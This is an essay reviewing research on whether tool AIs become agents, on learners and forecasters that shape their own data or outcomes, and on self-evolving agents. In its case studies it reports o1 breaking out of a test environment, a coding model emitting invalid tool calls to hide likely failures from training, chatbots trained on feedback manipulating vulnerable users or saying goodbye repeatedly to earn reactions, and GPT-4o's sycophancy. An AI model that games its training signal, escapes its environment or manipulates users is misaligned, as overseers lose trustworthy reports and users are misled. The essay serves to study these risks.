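In the early 2010s, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that people worried about AI were neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument, whose main example is Google Maps. The software scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the user can ignore. A tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity and summarises the result for a person, whereas an agent carries out the action itself after the same calculation. Karnofsky expected that even very advanced AI could work as a tool, since programmers can normally separate calculating the best action from carrying it out.

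Google Maps also searches, so internal search doesn't refute Karnofsky's argument. A more serious difficulty is that a programmer wrote the two steps of his tool separately, while nobody writes the steps of a trained network. A contributor to *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* proposes that a tool should choose its answer separately from how it presents the answer, so that it doesn't pick words for their effect on the reader. This requirement is sensible, but checking it in a trained network would take evidence of a kind that researchers have only begun to collect. Predictions can also affect outcomes even when they aren't chosen for that purpose. The same contributor concedes that the more specific the distinction gets, the less confident anyone can be that powerful AI systems will conform to it.

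In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler criticised picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent and proposed a broad collection of AI services instead. Hubinger and colleagues partly agree. They suggest that many systems with restricted tasks could together offer general capabilities with less risk of mesa-optimisation, because internal search has less of an advantage on a narrow task. Their toy model supports this for each service on its own but doesn't cover connected services.

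The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose out to agents. His economic argument is that a human who approves every action becomes a bottleneck. If the human accounts for half of the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed. He also argues that acting helps a system learn, because it can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiments to run. He adds that an agent can always restrict itself to giving advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

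Gwern acknowledges that this last step assumes the agent has learned when to hold back. Many of his examples of useful action are also modest. A program that picks its own training examples has more freedom than one that doesn't, but it is still far from pursuing a goal in the world. Designers can grant such freedoms one at a time. The economic argument is harder to answer, but it concerns what people will build, and it gives no reason to expect a predictor to become an agent if nobody changes it.

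Stuart Armstrong describes a different way a tool could become an agent in *Tools want to become agents*. If someone asks a powerful tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. The tool needs no hidden motive to propose this, only skill at planning. Someone still has to accept the plan, and Karnofsky's separation would hold up to that point, provided the person understands what they are accepting.

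*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that AI companies are deliberately building agents because users want them. It also argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more agent-like, and gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Such behaviour is evidence that a trained model can pursue an assigned task in ways its designers did not intend. It is weaker evidence that the model runs an explicit search internally, because a learned habit of working around obstacles could produce the same actions.

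*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later passage in which Drexler wrote that he did not mean to disregard concerns about agents and took their importance for granted. People therefore have to choose to design AI as bounded services and maintain that design.

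## Learners that change the data they receive

A news recommender is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it ranks articles and leaves the user to decide what to click. But the clicks become its next training data, so the articles it shows today affect what it learns from tomorrow. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave the name auto-induced distributional shift to a change in a learner's input data caused by the learner's own outputs. A crash-prediction program trained in summer also faces a shift when it snows, but that shift isn't auto-induced, because the program's predictions don't cause the snow.

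Auto-induced shift can raise a recommender's accuracy without making it better at predicting. Suppose half of a site's readers are sports fans, who click on sport 90% of the time, and the other half are general readers, who spread their clicks evenly over four topics. The best possible predictor gets 90% of the fans' clicks right and 25% of the general readers', or 57.5% overall. If general readers leave until they make up only a tenth of the audience, the same predictor is right 83.5% of the time. If they all stay but come to click on sport 60% of the time, its accuracy rises to 75%.

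Krueger and colleagues use "covariate shift" for a change in who uses the service and "concept shift" for a change in what a given user clicks on. Both are plausible on a real news site. Inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones, and experiments have found that people who see a false story once rate it as more accurate afterwards.

### Present, revealed and pursued

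Whether a learner exploits such a shift depends on how it learns. Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. The incentive is revealed to the learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than by chance, and hidden from it otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it shows the behaviour.

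On the imaginary news site, the recommender has an incentive to drive away general readers because sports fans are easier to predict. If the training rule adjusts the recommender after each click, using only the error on that click, it does not reward the recommender for driving readers away, so the incentive stays hidden. A developer who trained several recommenders and kept the most accurate ones after a month could reveal the incentive. The recommenders still might not pursue it, for instance because it is too hard to learn which articles drive readers away.

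Developers routinely hide incentives from models. For example, a model would score better if it memorised the test questions, so developers keep those questions out of its training data.

None of these definitions requires the learner to have a plan or a goal. The learner in the supervised test below consists of two adjustable numbers, too few to contain a learned optimiser, but it can still end up changing its own data.

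### A bad prediction that pays off later

At each step of the test, the learner predicts two random numbers, target 1 and target 2. Both average zero, so the best prediction for that step alone is 0 for each. Target 2 always has a variance of 1. Target 1 normally has a variance of σ², but if the learner's last prediction for target 2 was above 0.5, target 1's variance drops to zero, making it perfectly predictable.

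The score is the squared error. If a target has mean zero and variance v, predicting c gives an expected squared error of v + c². The learner's choice for target 2 therefore has these consequences:

| Prediction for target 2 | Expected error on target 2 now | Expected error on target 1 at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | σ² |
| Just above 0.5 | About 1.25 | 0 |

The bad prediction adds about 0.25 to the expected error now and removes σ² at the next step, so it reduces the total whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. With σ² = 1, a learner that keeps making it has a total expected error of 1.25 per step instead of 2.

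Ordinary gradient descent doesn't find this. The slope of the squared error (ŷ − y)² with respect to the prediction ŷ is 2(ŷ − y), which averages 2ŷ because y averages zero. Each update therefore moves the prediction towards 0 on average, and the formula has no term for the next step's variance.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. Each time a fixed number of steps has passed, it overwrites the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Between these replacements, each learner still uses gradient descent. But the targets are random, so a run of high values occasionally pushes one learner's prediction above 0.5. If this happens just before the scores are compared, that learner will probably have a lower error than the others, and the outer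 loop will tend to copy it.

The learners almost never exploited the shift in their data without the outer loop of population-based training, but large populations often did with it. The loss function and the task were the same in both cases. Larger populations are more likely to contain a learner that exploits the shift, and shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it. An engineer who added population-based training just to tune the learning rate could therefore also change how the learners behave.

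### Playing against one's past self

In the other test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both its current choice and its previous one. This is a form of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here the other player is the agent's own past self.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
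|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

When the agent cooperates, it lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. Constant cooperation earns 0 per step and constant defection earns −0.5. But Krueger and colleagues set the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it passes the test by defecting, because a learner concerned only with the present gains nothing by changing its future data.

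When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, agents in large populations again often failed. Some failed even with an interval of a single step, when the outer loop optimises over no longer a period than the agent does. The researchers suggest that this happens because an agent's successive actions are correlated. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is more likely to be receiving the benefit.

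They looked for each cause separately. An outer loop that adjusted the agents to raise their total reward over an interval produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. To isolate correlation, they used Q-learning with no outer loop. Their version keeps an average of the rewards received for each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But an agent that mostly repeats its previous action cooperates mainly after cooperating, which gives a reward of 0, and defects mainly after defecting, which gives −0.5. The averages can then stay close enough together for cooperation to continue.

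In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show in detail, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Of all 30 runs, 10 failed. All of them started from a favourable position, with an artificial memory of one bad defection and a first reward calculated as if the agent had just cooperated. Without that start, the agent always learned to defect. So a short-sighted learner can fail without an outer loop, but the result gives little reason to think this is common.

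### A remedy, and a simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates still loses 0.5, but the benefit of 1 goes to whichever learner arrives next, so cooperation no longer helps a learner outscore its rivals. Context swapping reduced undesirable behaviour in both tests to near the level without an outer loop, and it prevented the Q-learning failures. The main exception was small populations with very short intervals, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

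Their third experiment simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Whenever the recommender put an article at the top for a user, users of that type became more interested in that type of article, and they visited more or less often depending on how much the article interested them. A small network learned to predict clicks. The experiment ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using matching random seeds.

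With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the user base changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. One type of user typically took over the site within a few hundred steps. A more accurate recommender might change its users more for unrelated reasons, so it is more informative to compare learners of equal accuracy. Learners with the outer loop caused less shift than those without it when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive.

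The simulation can't show that real readers change, because its rules make simulated readers change. It tests only whether an outer loop makes the change bigger. The results had the same pattern only when the user types started out about equally common and the user base changed faster than individual interests did.

Context swapping failed on the simulated site. It had no clear effect on the shift when combined with the outer loop, and it slowed learning without one. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable there because the copies of the site become different, so that good recommendations in one are bad in another. But some of the extra shift may have had nothing to do with the incentive. With 20 learners and an interval of ten steps, no learner returned to the same copy before the next round of selection. Judging by the simpler tests, that should have removed most of the incentive.

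### Recommenders with real users

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a randomised experiment on a major short-video platform. The platform wanted its users to sleep more, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it boosted videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

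Luo and colleagues trace this to gaps in the recommender's data. It had rarely shown celebrity videos to some users who would have liked them, so it had little evidence of their interest and continued to show them few. The campaign broke this loop: users responded to the boosted videos, and the recommender learned from those responses and kept promoting related videos afterwards.

The shift in this case was incidental. What the recommender displayed determined what it could learn about its users, but no training rule rewarded it for keeping its data incomplete, and the platform's staff changed the data by boosting the videos. Luo and colleagues conclude that the system discovered an existing taste rather than creating a new one. The lasting rise in use doesn't settle this, since a taste acquired during the campaign would have the same effect. They also rely on changes in the mix of recommended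 videos and on differences between users who had seen much of this content before and those who had seen little.

A change in recommendations doesn't always change what people do, at least not quickly. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports a one-month field experiment on a platform for short-term jobs. A new algorithm clearly moved recommendations towards active job listings, but the share of active jobs that were filled did not detectably rise. Simulations in the paper suggest that it would rise later.

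Older evidence on users' opinions is mixed. Krueger and colleagues cite a 2015 study of 50,000 American internet users in which greater use of social media and search engines was associated with more exposure to opposing views, but also with greater ideological distance between users. Correlations like these can't show whether recommendations changed users' opinions.

### Models trained on their users' reactions

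Developers now also train language models on what users do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model on live interactions. Cursor can release a new version of the model about every five hours.

The training program originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, which is a faulty request to read a file or run a command. A failed task could therefore count against the model only if its tool calls were valid, and the model came to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The company fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad outcomes.

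In this case, training did favour a shift in the data. Broken calls kept likely failures out of the training data, which improved the model's score without helping anyone. This did not require any user to change. The case is good evidence for premise 2, because the model's outputs affected which data changed its weights while people were using it. But Jackson and colleagues give no figures for how often this happened, and the account comes from the company.

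They also describe a subtler problem. Part of the reward depended on the code the model wrote, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Editing rates would have fallen steeply if the company hadn't noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. This drift is hard to spot in a single conversation because asking a question is often the right choice.

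A learner's influence over its own test cases can also be useful. Cursor reports that a new version of its autocomplete model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and that the share users accept is 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions would hardly change if both versions had the same opportunities. Most of the improvement could then come from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected. The company presumably wants that, since unwanted suggestions are a nuisance, but the acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether the model writes better suggestions or is only more selective.

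At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot to attract "Love" reactions, a heart that users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers built a model to predict which replies would, used its predictions as part of the chatbot's reward, and compared three versions on real users:

| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Replies containing "bye" |
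|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

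This mostly exploits the score directly, without changing users first, and it isn't the main source of the gain. If replies containing "bye" earn twice the average rate, an extra 2% of them would raise the total by only about 2%, not 28%. Han and colleagues found that the chatbot's tone had become more cheerful, which probably explains more of the gain. They measured users' reactions, but not whether the users had changed.

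### When the user is part of the environment

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what could happen if feedback depended on influencing the user. They repeatedly retrained a small chatbot on approval and disapproval from simulated users, played by other language models. In one scenario, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who go ahead have a good experience in the simulation and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users took the harmful action far more often.

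This closely resembles the supervised test, because the model gets better ratings by changing the state of the person who will rate its next reply. The behaviour did not require an outer loop that selects among models, because training rewarded conversations in which the change had already improved the ratings.

In another scenario, the chatbot acted as a therapist, and only some users rewarded it for encouraging bad habits. Even when these were just 2% of users, it learned to recognise them from the conversation and behaved normally with everyone else. Adding safety training helped only a little. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

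Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. They also told the model that wrote the scenarios to hint that the vulnerable 2% were gullible or overdependent, so these users may have been easier to recognise than real ones. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find such an incentive when it is present, but not how often real users provide one.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common severe type, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Training a model only on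 such ratings would reward it for producing more such conversations.

There is less evidence that users change. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes experiments in which people exposed to a flattering chatbot became more certain that they were right and less inclined to apologise. They were also more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. If they did return, flattery would affect both the users and the data. But the experiments recorded only what people said they would do.

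Sharma and colleagues found users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and others who regretted sending messages it had written for them. They found no confirmed case of distorted value judgements, the closest of these three effects to a change in preferences. They warn against concluding much from this, because their method detects a distortion only if the user recognises it in the same conversation. The share of concerning conversations in the rated data rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but different people may have been leaving ratings by the end, so the rise could be due to covariate shift rather than a change in any individual.

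In a month-long study of 981 ChatGPT users by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the chatbot's more humanlike voice made no difference to users' mental and social outcomes, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average, but this may be because people who are already lonely or distressed use a chatbot more.

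### Choosing between versions

A company that tests several versions of a model on its users and releases the most popular one is running something like an outer loop. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this change, combined with others, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

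The ratings explain why training might favour flattery, but the company's choice of which version to release may also have mattered. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidate versions and tested a handful on some users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred one version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought this version felt off, but the company released it anyway.

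A rating applies to one reply, but the return rate depends on what happens to users over days. If flattery makes people more reliant on a chatbot, and reliance brings them back, choosing versions by their return rate could reveal an incentive that ratings of single replies would hide. This resembles population-based training only to a limited extent, because there was one round of selection among a few candidates and people made the final decision. Users may also have come back just because they liked the replies, with no change in what they wanted.

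To find out, a company could adapt the simpler tests and develop two series of models, keeping the versions with the best return rate in one and those that independent judges rate highest in the other. It would randomly assign each user to one series and, after some months, move everyone to the same model. Any remaining difference between the groups would have to come from the users, including which of them had stayed. Comparing both groups with a third, whose model never changed, would indicate how much change happens without selection and how much each kind of selection adds.

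## Predictions that affect their own accuracy

A recommender changes the data it will learn from later. A published forecast can change the outcome that will decide its own score, because people may read it and then cause or prevent the event. *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a short story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, is about a machine that a company trains only to predict. The staff disagree about whether it will come to favour predictions that bring about their own truth. The argument that it will has three steps:

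1. People act on the predictions, so the predictions change what happens. This assumes nothing about the learning algorithm.
2. Some questions then have several possible answers, each of which would turn out right if the machine gave it. This requires the predictions to have a fairly strong effect.
3. The machine has to end up with one of these answers, and the pressure to be accurate may favour one that makes the world easier to predict. This assumes that the algorithm somehow takes the effects of its predictions into account.

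A mathematician in the story objects to step 3 because ordinary learning only moves outputs towards what has already happened, so the machine's predictions might cycle without ever reaching a self-fulfilling one. An economist compares the inside of the machine to a prediction market, where traders earn money by improving on the current forecast. A trader who could cause a surprise would profit from being the only one to expect it. This version assumes much more, because the machine would have to contain competing parts that can plan, in effect several learned optimisers.

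### Two ways of being accurate

A fixed-point prediction is one that is accurate once its own effect on the outcome is included. Suppose a newspaper announces a probability p that the shops will run out of flour this week. The announcement makes some readers stock up, so the true probability of a shortage is

q = 0.2 + 0.5p

Shortages occur in 20% of weeks if the paper announces a probability of 0, and in 70% if it announces 1. The only fixed point, where the announced probability equals the actual frequency, is 0.4, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

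The paper could reach 0.4 by retraining. It announces 0 for a while, counts how often shortages occur, announces that frequency instead, and repeats. Its announcements are 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on, and the distance to 0.4 halves each time.

It could also look for the announcement with the lowest expected squared error. That error is q(1 − q) + (q − p)². The first term measures how uncertain the event is, and the second measures how far the announced probability p is from the true probability q.

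| Announced p | True q | Uncertainty | Misreporting | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The total simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1p, so the paper scores best by announcing 0. It would tell its readers that a shortage is impossible, though one would occur in a fifth of all weeks. This false reassurance scores best because calm readers make shortages rarer and therefore easier to predict.

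Which of the two results a machine reaches depends on how it learns, as Treutlein and Hudson explain in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. The slope of the expected error has one part for the prediction itself and another for its effect on the world:

2(p − q) + 0.5(1 − 2p) = 0.1

Gradient descent on observed outcomes uses only the first part, because the training program treats each outcome as given. That part is zero at p = 0.4, so training settles on the honest answer. A method that tries out different announcements and reinforces those that score well responds to both parts, so its announcements move towards 0. Q-learning can do this, as can a search over training settings that compares total scores, much as population-based training can reveal a hidden incentive. The mathematician in the parable is therefore partly right about gradient descent, which doesn't search for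 predictions with convenient effects but can still end at a self-fulfilling one.

In the flour example, both methods have the same purpose and use the same score. Their results differ only because they use different rules for changing the prediction. This illustrates that a system's behaviour depends on its dynamics, not on its intended purpose.

### Why a better score doesn't solve the problem

Proper scoring rules are a standard tool for encouraging honest forecasts. They give the highest expected score to a forecaster who reports exactly what they believe, as long as the report doesn't affect the outcome. Squared error and the logarithmic loss used to train language models are both proper scoring rules.

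Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examined what happens without that condition. They assume an expert, human or machine, who knows how each report would change the outcome and picks the report with the best expected score. They show that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with a single fixed point where some other report scores better. They also show that if the influence varies smoothly and at random, then under fairly mild conditions a best-scoring report strictly between the extremes has zero probability of being honest.

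They also limit how dishonest the best report can be:

distance between p and q ≤ L × M / γ

L is the most the actual probability can change per unit of change in the report, and is 0.5 in the flour example. M is the steepest slope of the curve of expected scores for honest reports, and γ is its smallest curvature. The bound requires both this curve and the influence to be differentiable. For squared error and a yes-or-no event, the bound becomes |q − p| ≤ L × |p − ½|. If L is below 1, the report is also within L/(1 − L) × |p − ½| of the fixed point. In the flour example, the limits for an announcement of 0 are 0.25 and 0.5, and the actual distances are 0.2 and 0.4.

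Misreporting can fall quickly as a prediction's influence weakens. If q were 0.3 + 0.25p, the fixed point would still be 0.4, but the best-scoring announcement would be 0.35 and the true probability 0.3875. Halving the readers' response cuts the misreporting from 20 percentage points to less than 4.

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if L has a known limit, choosing a suitable proper scoring rule can make the best report as close to honest as one likes. However, the rule must count mistakes at some probabilities far more than mistakes at others. With L = 0.5 and a permitted error of 0.01, their rule makes accuracy near ⅔ about 360 times as important as accuracy near ½, and they show that any rule with such a guarantee has a similar imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero for a given L.

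To see how large the errors might be, they simulated 948 random linear influences on events with five possible outcomes. Under a version of the squared error, the report with the best score was on average 0.10 away from the true distribution, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities. This toy setting doesn't show how strongly real forecasts affect events. The theorems are about a predictor that takes its own influence into account when optimising its score, so they don't apply to every system trained with a proper score.

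### Retraining until nothing changes

Many developers retrain a model when it no longer matches the world. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a statistical theory of this practice in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely.

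Let D(θ) be the data that result when the bank uses a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ be the loss. Each round of retraining chooses the best model for the data that the last one produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

If this returns the same model, the model is performatively stable. A model is performatively optimal if its loss on the data it produces is no higher than any other model's loss on the data that other model produces. In the flour example, 0.4 is stable and 0 is optimal.

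Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth, the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount, and the data do not change too much when the model changes slightly. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. For example, suppose drivers avoid any road with a forecast of congestion, so that q = 1 − p. Starting from 0, the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever, although 0.5 would be right. Limiting the jump from one model to the next can help, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of this research, describes a version of retraining that does this. In the road example, moving the forecast only halfway towards the new data gives 0.5 at once.

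Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together, but they can be far apart when predictions strongly influence outcomes. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss. This also happens if q = 0.1 + 0.8p. Retraining leads to a forecast of 0.5, where the expected squared error is 0.25, whereas announcing either 0 or 1 would give an error of 0.1. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the forecast is for. A lender may care mainly about the loss, but a reader who wants to know the chance of a shortage is better served by 0.5, because it matches the actual probability once announced.

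Honesty doesn't settle everything either, because there may be several honest answers. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, with

q = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Retraining from any forecast below 0.6 leads to 0.1, and retraining from any forecast above 0.6 leads to 0.9, so the bank's prospects depend on the starting forecast. The forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 are attractors, much like the stable states of a Hopfield network. A predictor that minimised its expected squared error directly would be worse for the bank. It would forecast a run with certainty, and a run would follow 94.6% of the time. Its expected squared error would be 0.054, compared with 0.09 at either attractor.

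An auditor could not detect a forecast's influence on outcomes just by comparing the two. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape outcomes while their forecasts remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. The auditor would have to vary or withhold the forecast and see whether the outcomes changed.

Most of this work is mathematical. The experiments by Perdomo and colleagues start from real data but use a model of how people respond. The theory gives good reason to expect retraining to reach a fixed point when the theory's conditions hold, but much less reason to think that a particular deployed model has reached one.

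### Does the predictor need to know about itself?

John Maxwell responded to the parable in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), arguing that an ordinary predictor wouldn't make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. He calls machine-learning systems "dualists" because they handle data about themselves like any other data. He contrasts them with a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued, realises that publishing this would bring the price down, and looks for a column that would still be true after people had read it. Someone would have to build that extra check into a machine-learning system.

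Maxwell also points out that a predictor can't use its own prediction as an input while still computing it. If it simulated itself, the simulation would have to contain another simulation, and so on without end. In practice it would probably use a rough description of itself instead.

Maxwell offered a prize for a clear account of what could still go wrong, and several replies challenged him on the role of self-knowledge. Lukas Finnveden argued that selection is enough to produce self-fulfilling predictions, even without self-knowledge. If the company trains the machine on events that happen after people have read its predictions, versions whose predictions come true will score better and be kept. Maxwell had in mind supervised learning on a fixed set of past cases, where the predictions can't affect the answers. His argument is strong for that case, provided nobody later retrains the model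 on outcomes it has influenced.

Vanessa Kosoy gave a simple model of a predictor that has no self-knowledge and never learns that its predictions affect outcomes. It assumes that two outcomes, A and B, occur at fixed rates, and it makes each prediction at random according to its current estimate of those rates. When it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and when it predicts B, B always happens. Suppose it begins by predicting only A. B then happens 1% of the time, so after retraining it predicts B 1% of the time. Each full round of retraining cuts the share of A by 1% of its current value, so after 230 rounds only a tenth of the predictions are A. Eventually the predictor always predicts B.

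The winning reply, from a contributor called Bunthut, concerned the rough description. Suppose the machine's picture of the world includes a box on somebody's desk whose answers are always self-fulfilling and lead to as many paperclips as possible. The machine can work out what such a box would answer without simulating it in detail. If the machine is itself that box, giving that answer confirms the description. This shows that a detailed self-model isn't necessary, but it doesn't explain why a machine would have such an odd belief.

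Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, argues that a predictor might make self-fulfilling prophecies without being self-aware. It may have only the outside view that "its predictions always seem to come true", which a good record would support. If it revises its forecast until everything fits, including that belief, it may stop only at a fixed point, which is a prediction that comes true when it is issued. The same could happen if it held this belief about another company's predictor. Maxwell later doubted that this would always occur, because correcting one part of the forecast can make another part inconsistent.

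Evan Hubinger challenged the dualist assumption. He argued that a network that already has machinery for making predictions would be simpler if it reused that machinery to model itself, and that training tends to favour simple models. Maxwell replied that a network could reuse the machinery without recognising it as its own. Neither had an experiment to settle the point. The answer affects whether a machine could deliberately choose among fixed points, but Kosoy's predictor drifts to one whoever is right.

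### Predicting a world that never reads the answer

One remedy is to have the system predict what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a training scheme for this. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. In their scheme, a random event occasionally erases the oracle's answer before anyone can read it. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. In all other cases the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read its answer afterwards:

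reward = I × S(outcome, answer)

I is 1 if the answer was erased and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle can earn a reward only when no one reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. Its best answer is the expected outcome in a world where no one reads that answer. This holds only if the scoring system is secure against manipulation.

This design makes the oracle less accurate when people do read its answer. If the chance of a flour shortage would be 20% with the forecast unread, the oracle answers 20%, and readers then push the true chance up to 30%. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Once people had read the forecast, a company's actual profit was 70% of what it would have been if nobody had read it, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly for the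 case where nobody read the forecasts, but when people did read them, a company with a forecast of 6 made 7.8. To match the actual profit after people read it, the forecast would have had to be 10.5.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that someone who asks about future risks hopes for self-defeating predictions, ones that lead people to prevent the harm. If an oracle predicts that a dam will fail and engineers then repair it, the prediction was useful even though it turned out wrong. But a system scored on whether its predictions came true would get a lower score for giving that warning.

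The oracle also learns slowly, because it trains only on erased answers. If 1% are erased, 500 training examples require 50,000 questions. Each time an answer is erased, people have to go without it, and the outcome must still be measurable. To ask whether a medical treatment works, they would have to test the treatment even when the oracle's answer had been erased. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model of the world that the system uses for planning. Users then lose no answers, but the forecasts are only as good as that model.

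Other predictors create a further problem. After an erasure, people must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world shaped by the second one's answer. Maxwell suggests asking a predictor to assume that people will ignore every such system, and then asking separately what would happen if they took a particular action. But Bunthut had already noticed that the answer depends on why people would take the action, and that in most of the worlds where they take it, the reason might be another prediction. He tentatively suggested asking only about actions that people would take immediately, before they could learn anything new.

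## Agents that rewrite their own memory, tools and code

Recommenders and forecasters change when somebody retrains them. A language model with frozen weights can also change its behaviour from one month to the next, if the software around it saves notes on past tasks and adds them to later prompts. Such software often turns the model into an agent by carrying out commands the model writes, for example to run a program or issue a refund, and feeding the results back as new input.

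A self-evolving agent makes lasting changes to its own model, memory, tools or workflow based on experience. In their survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) count a change only if it affects how the agent solves later tasks. An agent that reads a failed test and corrects the program it is working on has changed only the program. It has also changed itself if it saves a note about the cause and reads that note during a later task, but not if it never reads the note again.

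Zhou and colleagues also require a coding agent's later work to improve. That requirement makes sense in a survey of useful techniques, but an agent that gets better at one thing and worse at another has changed just as much as one that only improves.

### When a memory stops being passive

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write θ for an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow taken together. On task i, the agent acts and receives feedback, for instance a test result or a customer's rating. An update rule f then combines the record of its actions, τᵢ, with the feedback, rᵢ, to produce the agent that will face the next task:

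θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

The designer writes f, normally to raise the agent's scores. But τ and r depend on which tasks come in and what the agent does with them, so the designer doesn't know what the agent will be like after a hundred tasks.

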